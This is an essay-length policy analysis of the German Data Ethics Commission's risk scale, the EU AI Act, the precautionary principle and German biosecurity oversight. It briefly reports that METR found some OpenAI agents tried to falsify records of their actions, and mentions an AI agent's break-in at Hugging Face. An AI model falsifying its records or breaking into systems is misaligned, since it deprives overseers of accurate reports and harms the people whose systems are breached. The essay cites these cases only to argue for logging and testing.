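The governing parties had promised the commission in their coalition agreement of early 2018. The government set it up on 18 July, and it started work on 4 September, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission*. Its one-year remit covered only digital technology, so its work cannot show what a standing body with a general mandate would do, although any such body could use its scale.

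The government asked the commission about AI, data, and decisions that rely on algorithms. The commission regarded AI as only one kind of algorithmic system, so it combined the questions about AI with those about algorithmic decisions. A simple formula for ranking jobseekers therefore comes under the same rules as a neural network that ranks them. But AI also lost its separate heading, which would have been the obvious place to discuss what more capable systems might do.

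The Data Ethics Commission had sixteen members, according to the University of Cologne's *The Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion to the German Federal Government*. Its spokespersons were Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist, and Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor. The other members included the federal data protection commissioner, the heads of the main consumer and industry federations, and Judith Simon.

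Another member, the computer scientist Marit Hansen, described the commission's work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation. Lawyers predominated, far outnumbering people from information technology, and few members had thorough training in ethics. The members met for at least two days a month. They agreed quickly on abstract principles but disagreed on details, so they worked through concrete cases. In October 2019 they delivered a 240-page opinion with 75 recommendations, all adopted by consensus.

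### How the scale works

A system's place on the scale depends on its "criticality", which combines how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. To judge severity, the Data Ethics Commission considers which rights are at stake (such as life, privacy or protection from discrimination), how badly individuals could suffer and how many could be affected. It also counts harm to society as a whole, which may be much greater than the sum of the individual harms.

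The likelihood of harm depends on how much of the decision the software takes over, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. Reversibility may be included because people can correct a reversible mistake before it does lasting harm, although it seems to affect how bad a mistake is rather than how probable it is. It also matters who runs the system, because customers can leave a bank unless it dominates the market, but they can't choose a different tax authority.

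| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; ordinary product quality rules still apply |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, labelling, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before launch, where justified |
| 4 | Serious | Also closer oversight, possibly through a permanent live connection to the supervisor; publication of the factors used and their weights |
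| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The executive summary has no formula for combining likelihood and severity. The commission wanted legislators to develop one set of criteria for all algorithmic systems. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, told Fortune (2019) that thousands of systems already existed and that several "might fall between categories".

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected to the scale's reach in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), complaining that the commission saw potential for harm even in the algorithm of a drinks machine. But that machine would surely belong on Level 1, which requires no special measures. Slides from the University of Trier (2021) on the commission's position likewise state that most algorithmic systems need no regulation.

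The commission applies the scale to the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the developers, the training data, the staff who use the software, the place where they use it and any later adjustments. Hansen's example in FIfF-Kommunikation is an email spam filter. Few people understand how it works, but it is not very critical as long as it moves messages to a folder that the user checks from time to time. If the same algorithm deleted the messages, someone could miss a job offer.

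### A tool that flags benefit claims for fraud

Suppose a city receives 200,000 benefit claims a year and buys software to find the fraudulent ones. An assessor could classify it as follows:

1. **Describe the whole system.** The software scores each claim. Caseworkers investigate those with high scores and can suspend payment.
2. **Establish who decides.** The commission calls a decision *algorithm-based* if a person uses the score as information, *algorithm-driven* if the score leaves her little real choice, and *algorithm-determined* if the result follows automatically. A caseworker with five minutes per claim is probably making algorithm-driven decisions, whatever her job description promises.
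3. **Judge the severity.** A family whose payments stop may be unable to pay the rent. If past inspectors concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, the software may learn to do the same, so discrimination is possible too. The operator is the state, and claimants cannot go elsewhere.
4. **Judge the likelihood.** Say 1% of claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones, so about six in every seven people under suspicion have done nothing wrong.
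5. **Assign a level.** If payments continue until a caseworker has investigated, Level 3 seems right. If a high score stops them at once, Level 4 is more appropriate, because even a later repayment may not get a family its home back.

The Data Ethics Commission treats all use of algorithmic systems by public authorities as particularly sensitive and requires at least a comprehensive risk assessment, so none of these systems can be placed at Level 1. It also wants officials to be able to justify individual decisions and to override automatic enforcement.

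The scale works well here because it directs the assessor to the facts that matter and lets the city lower the risk level by changing its procedure without touching the code. The remedies still need thought. If the city publishes the factors and their weights, as Level 4 may require, it helps honest claimants contest their scores but also shows dishonest claimants what to hide.

### A model with thousands of uses

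An assessor would have trouble with the first step of classifying a general-purpose language model, because there is no single system to describe. Asking the model for a soup recipe is a Level 1 use. A travel company's chatbot might belong on Level 2, software that ranks job applicants on Level 3 and the city's fraud tool on Level 4. A court that let the model decide cases would break the commission's rule that algorithms may perform only peripheral tasks in the justice system.

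The sensible choice is to classify each application of a model separately. If the assessor instead gave the whole model the level of its most dangerous use, a supervisor would also have to oversee harmless uses such as writing soup recipes, or the state would have to ban the model altogether. An average of the levels would be meaningless. Classifying by application works for most of the harms that AI ethics is concerned with. For example, an employer is responsible for how it ranks applicants, and a city is responsible for its fraud tool.

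This leaves nobody responsible for assessing the model itself. The travel company cannot examine the training data or test whether the model can plan a cyberattack. A fault in the model could disable a thousand Level 2 applications on the same day, even if each operator had correctly reported that its own chatbot could do little harm. Criminal uses, such as asking the model for help with a biological weapon, would also go unassessed because criminals will not report them.

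An assessor could treat the model as a system of its own, because the commission's definition of a sociotechnical system includes the development phase and its measure of severity includes harm to society as a whole. The commission also had a suitable principle, "foresighted responsibility", under which people who handle data must allow for cumulative effects, effects of scale and future technology, but it put this principle in its chapter on data. The likelihood of harm from a model would still depend on thousands of users whom the assessor cannot know in advance. These problems were not pressing in 2019, when few people had used such a model.

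### General AI, misuse and very rare disasters

The executive summary's chapter on algorithms does not mention general AI. Its principle of security requires systems to withstand attacks and misuse. The commission also wants developers to protect people and the environment from harm that a system itself may cause. Taken literally, this would cover AI agents that break into another company's computers, but the summary gives no such example.

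Highly autonomous systems appear mainly in the recommendations on liability. The Data Ethics Commission rejects making such systems legal persons that pay for the damage they cause. It recommends holding the operator liable instead, as a bank is liable for an employee who checks customers' credit. This fits the Ethics Council's later view that only people can be responsible. Operator liability is a good rule for a wrongly refused loan, but a weaker deterrent against catastrophe, because no company could pay for damage on that scale.

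Another recommendation, more useful for large accidents, would require operators of sensitive applications to log the program runs of software that could cause lasting harm. Such records help against both present harms and loss of control. METR's investigators needed records of this kind to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, and a claimant's lawyer could use them to find out why the city stopped a payment.

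The lack of a formula matters most for very rare disasters. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. An assessor who focused on the odds might call its potential for harm negligible and choose Level 1, while one who focused on the death toll might call it untenable and choose Level 5. Both could defend their choice using the scale's wording, and the commission's summary does not explain how to decide between them.

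### From the five levels to the AI Act

The commission intended its scale for the EU from the start and recommended an EU regulation on algorithmic systems with general rules for every sector. The consumer federation vzbv, which was represented on the commission, published its demands to European legislators in *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019) the day the opinion came out. AlgorithmWatch expected the ideas to reach the EU soon because Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, was German and had promised rules on AI. Woopen, a member of the Data Ethics Commission, chaired the European Group on Ethics at the time, and another member worked for the European Commission.

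In February 2020 the European Commission described the German five-level proposal in its white paper on AI, but suggested only a single high-risk class. It proposed its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the draft classified a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. Providers of such systems would have to manage risks, document their work, keep logs, allow human oversight and have the system assessed before selling it.

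The final Act has four categories, which *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. They correspond roughly to the German levels if Levels 3 and 4 are combined. But the Act covers only AI, relies heavily on a list of high-risk uses where the commission wanted general criteria, and has no equivalent of the supervisor's live connection.

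It is hard to say how much of this came from Germany. The University of Vienna's *Data Ethics Commission under scrutiny* (2024), a report on a talk by Wendehorst, credits the commission with providing the basis for the EU's laws on data and algorithms. Wendehorst led the commission and is a professor at the university, so neither is neutral. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) uses the five levels to explain the EU's approach because the commission set out the logic so clearly, but this shows only that the two are similar. The white paper is better evidence because it proves that the drafters knew about the proposal. Even so, they may well have arrived at a graded system without it, because regulators had long graded other products by risk.

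The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models did not come from the scale. The European Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations, after the draft's focus on intended purpose had proved unsuitable for models without one. The duties cover models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Regardless of what customers use the model for, its provider must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

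### What a single scale makes visible

Like the ratings in Noetel's survey of experts, the commission's criteria cover death, discrimination and damage to society in a single assessment. An assessor who gives a biased recruitment tool a higher risk level than a fragile power grid control system has to explain why, and others can challenge her reasons.

The level does not show most of those reasons. Two systems may both be on Level 4, one because it treats thousands of people unfairly every week and the other because it might one day cause an explosion. Publishing the weights helps the people the first system treats unfairly but does not contain the explosion. An assessment would be more useful if it recorded severity, likelihood and reversibility separately before giving the level.

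A danger that belongs to no particular application may never be assessed at all, even if no assessor thinks it unimportant, because there is no application to list it under. The EU dealt with this by adding a second classification, for models. That was an improvement, but it also brought back some of the division between AI ethics and AI safety, with discrimination mostly under the rules for uses and loss of control under the rules for models.

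Software that prioritizes emergency patients could fall under both sets of rules if it runs on one of the most capable models. The software's supplier would check whether it disadvantages some groups of patients, and the model's developer would check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer then trained the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, the software might begin to fail patients with rare infections, and both companies could miss this even if each had done its own assessment properly.

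## The precautionary principle applied to everyday harms and to catastrophe

Anyone who uses the Data Ethics Commission's scale must judge how likely a harm is, but there may be no usable estimate for a disaster that has never happened. European law addresses this problem with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about serious harm is not by itself a reason to delay protection. Governments have applied the principle to chemicals, food and the climate, and people worried about either present AI harms or catastrophe could use it too.

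### From German environmental law to the European Union

The precautionary principle comes from the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of West German environmental law in the 1970s. *Vorsorge* means taking care in advance, and Ekman similarly describes precaution in *Precautionary principle* as action taken early and with foresight. The principle allowed the authorities to reduce pollution before anyone had proved exactly what damage it did.

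The UN General Assembly recognised the precautionary principle in 1982, in the World Charter for Nature. At the 1992 Rio conference, governments agreed that a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The EU wrote the principle into its treaty in the same period. Article 191 of the current treaty bases environmental policy on the principle but does not define it.

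The European Commission later set out the guidelines in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). National ministers had asked for them in 1999, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism. The Commission held that the principle applies not only to the environment but also to human, animal and plant health.

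This scope clearly covers a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, but not a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, because the tool harms neither health nor the environment. The same reasoning can cover discrimination and privacy only if legislators decide to extend it.

### Harm, evidence, response and conditions

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, builds the principle on three conditions, concerning harm, evidence and remedy. The European Commission gives each of them a legal content and adds limits on what governments may do:

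- **Harm.** The possible damage must be greater than the level of protection a society has chosen would allow. Politicians set that level, not scientists.
- **Evidence.** Scientists must first evaluate the danger as completely as they can. Precaution begins where their evaluation leaves the risk uncertain. Officials need neither a proven cause nor a calculated probability, and they must take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible.
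- **Response.** Governments can fund research, warn the public, restrict a product or ban it. They may also decide to do nothing.
- **Conditions.** Measures must be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike and fit with measures in similar fields. Governments must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review their measures as the science develops.

Under the precautionary principle, the comparison of costs and benefits covers more than money. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that an EU court has interpreted the principle as giving public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

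Versions of the principle differ in whether they permit a response or demand one. The Rio wording only removes an excuse for waiting. Participants at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in the United States went further, declaring that people should take precautionary measures and that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. The EU takes a middle course. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide this case by case and cannot require it for all products.

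### The Kalkar reactor and residual risk

Zero risk is impossible, so a precautionary rule needs a way to determine how much risk may remain. The German Constitutional Court dealt with this in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site wanted the courts to revoke the reactor's licence. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for a technology that uses plutonium, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

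The judges upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. They read the Act as permitting no residual *damage* but some residual *risk*, since nobody can exclude a future accident with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and it must be lower the more serious the consequences would be.

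The court gave no formula for this. The simplest one would be

maximum acceptable probability = k ÷ number of deaths,

where k is the expected number of deaths a year that a society will tolerate. If k were 0.01, an accident that kills one person could have a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and one that kills a million people could have a probability of 1 in 100 million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which an assessor could place at either end of the Data Ethics Commission's scale, would then be a hundred times too high. A society that fears mass death more than the same number of separate deaths could make the limit fall faster.

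Two other parts of the judgment are useful for AI. Legislators tied safety to existing scientific knowledge instead of fixed technical rules, so the standard can rise without a new law. The judges called this a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. They also held that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments call it into question.

However, the court could wait, because Kalkar was a prototype and parliament would not decide on industrial use before the 1990s. Legislators have no such interval with AI, because companies can release a model to millions of users within days of finishing it. The interval mattered a great deal at Kalkar. Marth, in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, records that builders finished the reactor in 1985 despite repeated political interference. By then the state's governing party had turned against nuclear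 power, and the reactor never went into service.

### Three decision rules

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule for choosing between options. The first rule below is the standard alternative to precaution, and the other two are attempts to express it:

- **Expected value.** Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results: EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s), where a is an option and s is a possible state of the world. Choose the option with the highest total.
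- **Maximin.** Find the worst outcome of each option, min v(a, s), and choose the option for which this is highest. Probabilities play no part.
- **Restricted maximin.** Use maximin only under four conditions, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted from John Rawls in 2006. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities; the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and the threats are realistic.

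The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains why maximin needs restricting. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Gardiner's restricted version fits ordinary cases of prudence, such as buying insurance.

The table compares the rules for two imaginary AI systems. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of benefit, and the tests are assumed to find every fault before release.

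| | Benefits software that may be biased | Advanced model that may cause a mass-casualty disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fault | 40% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Release now: without fault / with fault | +10 / −30 | +100 / −1,000,000 |
| Test first: without fault / with fault | +7 / 0 | +85 / 0 |
| Expected value of releasing now | −6 | about +90 |
| Expected value of testing first | +4.2 | about +85 |
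| Choice under expected value | Test | Release |
| Choice under maximin | Test | Test |
| Choice under restricted maximin | Conditions not met; expected value favours testing | Test, if all four conditions hold |

All the rules favour testing the benefits software, because harm is likely and little is lost by the delay. They give different answers for the advanced model only when a disaster is very unlikely. Testing the model loses 15 units of value through delay, but avoids a loss of about a million units if a disaster would otherwise occur. Expected value therefore favours testing once the chance of disaster exceeds 15 in a million, or about 1 in 67,000. Nobody could distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 50,000 for an unprecedented event, so expected value cannot settle this choice.

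Maximin has a different weakness. If the tests could miss even one dangerous model, testing and immediate release would have the same worst outcome, so maximin would no longer favour testing. It would support only refusing to release the model. Restricted maximin avoids this extreme when people care a great deal about what they would lose by not releasing it, such as medicines the model could find that would save many lives.

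Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes something between expected value and maximin. Worse outcomes count for more than their probability, but better ones still count. With two outcomes, the formula is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r(p) expresses the attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance gets about twice its normal weight. Releasing the advanced model then scores about 80 and testing it about 85, so testing wins. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This is an attractive rule for governments, because it takes disaster seriously without treating every cost of precaution as irrelevant. It still needs a probability, though.

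### Why the evidence threshold comes first

All of this assumes that the disaster belongs in the table. If officials consider it unrealistic, they delete the outcome, and releasing the advanced model beats testing it by 100 to 85 under every rule. If they consider it realistic and Gardiner's other conditions hold, they should test first. OPECST's rapporteurs and the Karlsruhe reviewers, who found existential risk from AI unscientific or implausible, could therefore accept the precautionary principle and still hold that this danger fails the evidence condition.

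Hopster argues that a danger must pass a minimum threshold of evidence before its severity counts. Above that threshold, the worse the harm, the less additional evidence a government needs to justify precautions. Without the threshold, anyone could force a government to act by describing a terrible enough outcome. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks cause serious illness. The imagined harm is enormous, but it has no credible scientific basis, so no precaution is due.

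The threshold is harder to locate. For instance, a climate model might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050, but the model may be wrong. Carter and Peterson doubt that defenders of precaution can explain how to combine these two kinds of uncertainty, and for AI there is no established model at all.

Recent work on whether AI systems might be conscious faces the same problem. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends institutional safeguards for systems that pursue goals autonomously, model themselves and respond to norms, because we cannot rule out that they matter morally. This threshold is very low, and almost any imagined disaster would meet it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that precaution needs a probability threshold, and that nobody can apply one confidently without knowing whether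 a given system falls above or below it.

Using several thresholds of evidence can reduce the problem. A government needs less evidence to pay for research than to require tests, and less to require tests than to ban a product. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is enough to justify mandatory tests and logs for AI agents, while the evidence for the later steps of an extinction scenario so far justifies only research.

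Precaution can begin with a duty to examine the evidence. *Geoengineering, the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* concludes that under EU law, precaution requires authorities to review the relevant science comprehensively before they decide, but leaves them wide discretion afterwards. Technology assessment offices are well suited to such a review. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly recommends treating worst-case AI scenarios as hypotheses to test instead of basing policy mainly on them. It compares this approach with American nuclear regulation, which combines long-term risk models with lessons from accidents such as Three Mile Island. But it acknowledges that people often describe an AI catastrophe as final, with no chance to learn from it.

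### Proof of safety before release

Companies that want to sell medicines, pesticides or food additives in the EU must first provide evidence that they are safe. A similar rule for powerful AI would help address both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. A developer could submit one file with tests for unequal treatment, tests of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and evidence that operators can shut it down. One authority would read the whole file and might notice when a remedy for one danger makes another worse.

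*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution by 2035* (Barichella, 2026), a study from the Jacques Delors Institute in Paris, proposes controls that would cover much of this. For high-risk models, a compulsory "algorithmic passport" would record training data and bias tests, and outside assessors would replace part of the companies' self-assessment. The study also calls for "kill switches" for autonomous agents and yearly reviews of the AI Act's risk categories. Its most pessimistic scenario begins with mass unemployment, disinformation and power cuts and ends in a loss of control that endangers humanity. This is a plausible account of how the two concerns connect, but the study draws on 460 survey responses and twelve interviews, which show what people expect and not whether one step would lead to the next.

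Some precautions are worthwhile even if the catastrophe never comes. The economists Chisholm and Clarke, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call these "dual purpose" policies and give examples from climate policy that also improve the local environment. For AI, the logs that the Data Ethics Commission recommended are a good example. In practice, such measures also need less evidence of catastrophic risk to justify them, because their everyday benefits offset part of the burden.

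The evidence in a common file would be stronger for some harms than for others. A few thousand past claims may be enough to show that benefits software treats two groups differently. To be 95% confident that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than one run in 67,000, a developer would need about 200,000 independent runs without a fault. Even then, real users might do things that the testers had not tried, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions. Strict proof of safety is therefore impossible for rare disasters. The Kalkar standard is more realistic. It requires the developer to take the best precautions that current knowledge allows, and the state to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

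### Does precaution forbid every option?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle paralyses anyone who follows it. If the state must regulate every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence, it must also prevent the risks that come from regulation. The principle would forbid the state from allowing AI to read medical scans, because the AI could make mistakes, and from banning it, because tired doctors miss tumours that the AI could catch.

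Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that this criticism is a caricature. They say that most versions apply only to severe dangers and require that precautions not do more harm than they prevent, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply is convincing for the benefits software, because a few months of testing would do far less damage than wrongly stopped payments. It is less convincing for a model that might either help cause a pandemic or help stop one, because officials must then compare two catastrophes, and the principle does not determine which they should fear more.

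Sunstein also considers the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial, since hardly anyone demands absolute proof before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that even the weak version rules out ways of making decisions that would stall under uncertainty. It would, for example, rule out a parliament refusing to discuss loss of control over AI until someone had calculated its probability.

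Despite these criticisms, Sunstein supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the principle to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation against existential risk without conclusive evidence. That follows only if the danger is realistic, so critics and supporters of AI regulation still face the question of how much evidence is enough to show that it is.

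The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more technical objection, arguing that precautionary decision rules contradict reasonable conditions of rational choice. Critics answered that his proof assumes more knowledge of outcomes and likelihoods than people have when they need precaution. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* has since extended the result to cases without that knowledge. If this is right, no formula will capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and replaces Gardiner's rule with a collection of practices from navigation. Governments could accept this, because the EU's guidelines already set out a procedure rather than a formula.

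### Delay, innovation and lesser harms

Precaution also harms the people who suffer under an old system while a fairer or safer one spends, say, two years in testing. In Gardels's *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, the technology theorist Benjamin Bratton argues that Europe is repeating with AI the mistake it made with nuclear power, when it gave up a useful technology and came to depend on Russian oil and gas. He says caution about AI has driven talent abroad and left Europeans reliant on American and Chinese systems. Francesca Bria, formerly Barcelona's chief technology officer, replies that Europe's critics of technology are not to blame. She wants Europe to build its own AI as public infrastructure under democratic control.

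Bratton is right that delay has drawbacks, but nuclear power is a poor example of the legal principle. In the Kalkar case, the judges applied a precautionary standard and upheld the law that allowed the reactor, and it was politicians who later abandoned the reactor. Bria's answer does not show that precaution has few drawbacks. A government would have to estimate the drawbacks of each delay, as the EU's guidelines already require.

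Some opponents of regulation want an "innovation principle" instead, which *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes as promoting development with as little regulation as possible. The EU's guidelines already require counting lost benefits, so the principle adds nothing if that is all it demands. If it also presumes in favour of release, it reverses the precautionary principle by putting the burden of proof on the people who might be harmed. That presumption is reasonable for a recipe app, which its owner can withdraw, but not for a model whose published weights nobody can recall.

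The most important worry for AI ethics is that attention to catastrophe will crowd out everything else. If a regulator applied maximin to its whole budget, it would assign every inspector to the worst imaginable disaster and none to wrongful benefit decisions. Jonas's preference for predictions of disaster would also shift resources toward catastrophe.

The proportionality requirement prevents this if officials apply the principle to one decision at a time. They can require disaster tests for the few models that could cause a disaster and still inspect benefits software. The state also does not need precaution to act against harms that researchers have already demonstrated, such as a hiring tool's measurable bias. Ordinary anti-discrimination law covers those harms, and officials should not have to weigh them against speculative dangers when setting priorities.

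Precaution is useful for everyday harms whose effects are still uncertain. Nobody yet knows what years of conversation with chatbots do to a child, or how many skills a profession loses once software does its routine work. The European Commission applies the precautionary principle to effects that appear only ten or twenty years later, and notes that people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. A health ministry could rely on this to limit some chatbot features for children now, fund a long-term study, and lift the limits if the study finds no harm.

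## Biosecurity: how the same bodies handled a catastrophic risk in 2014 and 2026

German advisory bodies have twice assessed a danger that could kill a very large number of people and whose probability nobody could calculate, and they did not dismiss it as speculation either time. In 2014 the German Ethics Council examined biological research that terrorists could misuse, and in 2026 TAB examined whether AI makes biological weapons easier to produce.

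### The bird flu experiments

In 2012 two research groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced variants of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. People seldom catch H5N1, but it often kills those who do. The researchers wanted to know which changes could make the virus spread among humans, so that health services could prepare.

According to the German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014), an American advisory board first recommended that the researchers omit important methods and data from their papers. The World Health Organization supported full publication, with misgivings, although critics complained that its meeting had included too few biosecurity experts. The American board then accepted revised versions. Meanwhile, flu researchers suspended such experiments for a year to discuss how to proceed.

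The German government asked the council whether the country's laws and codes of conduct were adequate for such research, and whether they gave funders a sound basis for judging applications. In its answer of 7 May 2014, the council distinguished *biosafety*, protection against accidents, from *biosecurity*, protection against deliberate misuse. German has one word for both, *Biosicherheit*, and some measures serve both purposes, such as access controls that keep out thieves and careless visitors.

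The council concentrated on dual-use research of concern (DURC). It used the American board's definition, which covers work in the life sciences that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to damage public health, the environment or other important interests. The word "directly" excludes most research. The council estimated that Germany had fewer than ten such projects a year, because a review in the United States had found ten and Germany spends less on research. This rough estimate supported the case for regulation, since a new law would burden very few scientists.

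### Freedom of research against mass harm

The German constitution sets no express limit on freedom of research. The state may therefore restrict research only to protect something else that the constitution protects, such as life, health or the environment. Council members disagreed about whether bioterrorism was a concrete enough danger to justify such restrictions. Some considered the danger abstract and unlikely. Others replied that it was real and that many lives were at stake.

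Restrictions could also lead to deaths if they delayed a vaccine or a way to detect outbreaks. Supporters of restrictions answered that this argument applies only to projects that would produce one, and that nobody can predict which basic research projects will.

The German Ethics Council thought the usual method of comparing risks by severity and probability worked for laboratory accidents, where there is experience to draw on, but not for misuse. Experts can often estimate the damage from misuse, because a virus does the same harm whether a careless scientist or a terrorist releases it. But they cannot estimate the probability of an attack, because there have been few attacks and attackers either behave irrationally or plan carefully to avoid doing what others expect.

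The council considered several decision rules for such cases. It rejected maximin, as well as treating all outcomes as equally likely and minimising later regret. It settled on the weak version of the precautionary principle, from which it derived four requirements:

- The state needs good grounds for suspecting harm before it restricts research, but not scientific proof.
- The state and society must pay for research that reduces the uncertainty.
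- The state and scientists must take precautions, which in some cases can include a ban.
- The public must have a part in the discussion, because experts tend to favour the technical side of a question.

For this analysis the council drew repeatedly on a 2012 work co-written by Julian Nida-Rümelin, who later became one of the two spokespeople for its opinion on AI.

The council admitted that its approach left a gap, because except in extreme cases there was no accepted criterion for how great the possible damage must be to justify a ban when its probability is unknown. Its members divided over experiments that would make a microbe capable of causing a serious epidemic. Some wanted a presumption against these experiments, which a researcher could overcome only by showing that a direct, concrete and overriding benefit to human life and health was probable. Others wanted them assessed case by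 case, like all other dual-use research of concern (DURC), and refused only if the risk was indefensible. Only the first rule would stop an experiment when the evidence is unclear.

### The five recommendations

The council agreed on five sets of measures:

1. **Awareness.** Universities and training programmes should teach future scientists and laboratory staff about misuse.
2. **A national code of conduct.** Researchers in public and private institutions should check whether a less dangerous experiment would answer the same question, and in exceptional cases hold back results.
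3. **Conditions on funding.** Funders should support DURC only if the lead scientist accepts the code, and never after a negative vote by a new DURC commission.
4. **Legislation.** A law should define DURC, set up the commission with scientists, security experts and members of civil society, and oblige researchers to consult it before they start. The government should report to the Bundestag every four years on whether this works.
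5. **International rules.** Germany should work for a common definition of DURC, a similar commission for the EU and an international agreement.

In its press release, the German Ethics Council (2014) described the commission's approval as a condition of funding. The law would only have required researchers to consult the commission. A company that paid for its own experiments could apparently have continued after the commission voted against them, unless another law stopped it. Some members wanted to prevent this by requiring a federal agency's approval for every project.

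### The research organisations' alternative

The research funder DFG and the Leopoldina academy had started their own interdisciplinary work on the subject in 2013. They presented their recommendations on 26 June 2014, seven weeks after the council's opinion (Leopoldina, 2014). In them, the two organisations mention that the public expects scientists to develop ethical principles and procedures themselves (DFG and Leopoldina, 2014).

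The DFG and the Leopoldina wanted each research institution to write its own rules and set up a committee to advise its scientists, who would remain responsible for their decisions. To support these local committees, the two organisations created a joint committee, which first met on 13 February 2015, according to the DFG's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*.

The council's supporters thought this was too little. An article published by the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, argues that about ten cases a year would not burden researchers disproportionately and that an independent commission should judge the most dangerous projects. In this view, a code can be only part of regulation.

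The medical ethicist Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, took a similar position. The joint committee had suggested in 2016 that existing research ethics committees could assess dual-use projects. These committees mainly protect people who take part in medical studies. Salloch argued that they were poorly suited to the new task for three reasons:

- Professional ethics governs members of a profession, while the people most likely to misuse research are outsiders.
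- The committees know little about terrorism or biological warfare, and security agencies may be unable to share secret information with them.
- Scientists have an interest in letting research go ahead, because their careers depend on new results.

Salloch wanted self-regulation for education and advice, with legal oversight for the most dangerous work. She argued from what professions are and how they function, with only anecdotal evidence of how the committees handled actual cases. Her first two objections apply less to a specialised committee that includes security experts. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, and would also affect a national commission dominated by biologists.

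### Which model prevailed

Germany has mostly followed the DFG and the Leopoldina. During the 2013–2017 parliament, a motion in the Bundestag called for a law based on the council's proposals. But in 2026 TAB found that the German rules on DURC still consisted mostly of codes, guidelines and funders' conditions. Several laws on laboratories and infectious diseases also reduce the danger of misuse, though legislators wrote them mainly to prevent accidents.

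*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports from the joint committee's surveys that Germany had at least 122 local committees or comparable bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. The committees and comparable bodies considered at least 124 security-relevant cases between 2016 and 2023 and voted outright against nine. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert work for the Leopoldina, so their account is not independent of the system it describes.

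Nine negative votes could mean that most projects were safe, that committees were lenient, or that scientists never submitted the worst ideas. The other two figures work out to about one case per committee in eight years, so a typical committee has had hardly any practice. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that institutions can lose the expertise they have gained. A national commission would have seen all the serious cases and could have compared them.

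The voluntary model does have one advantage for AI, because the joint committee deals with almost every discipline, while the council's proposed law would have covered only the life sciences. Some committee members tested its guiding questions on a study in which software designed for drug safety had identified thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Local committees could also cover AI systems used only for research, which the EU's AI Act exempts.

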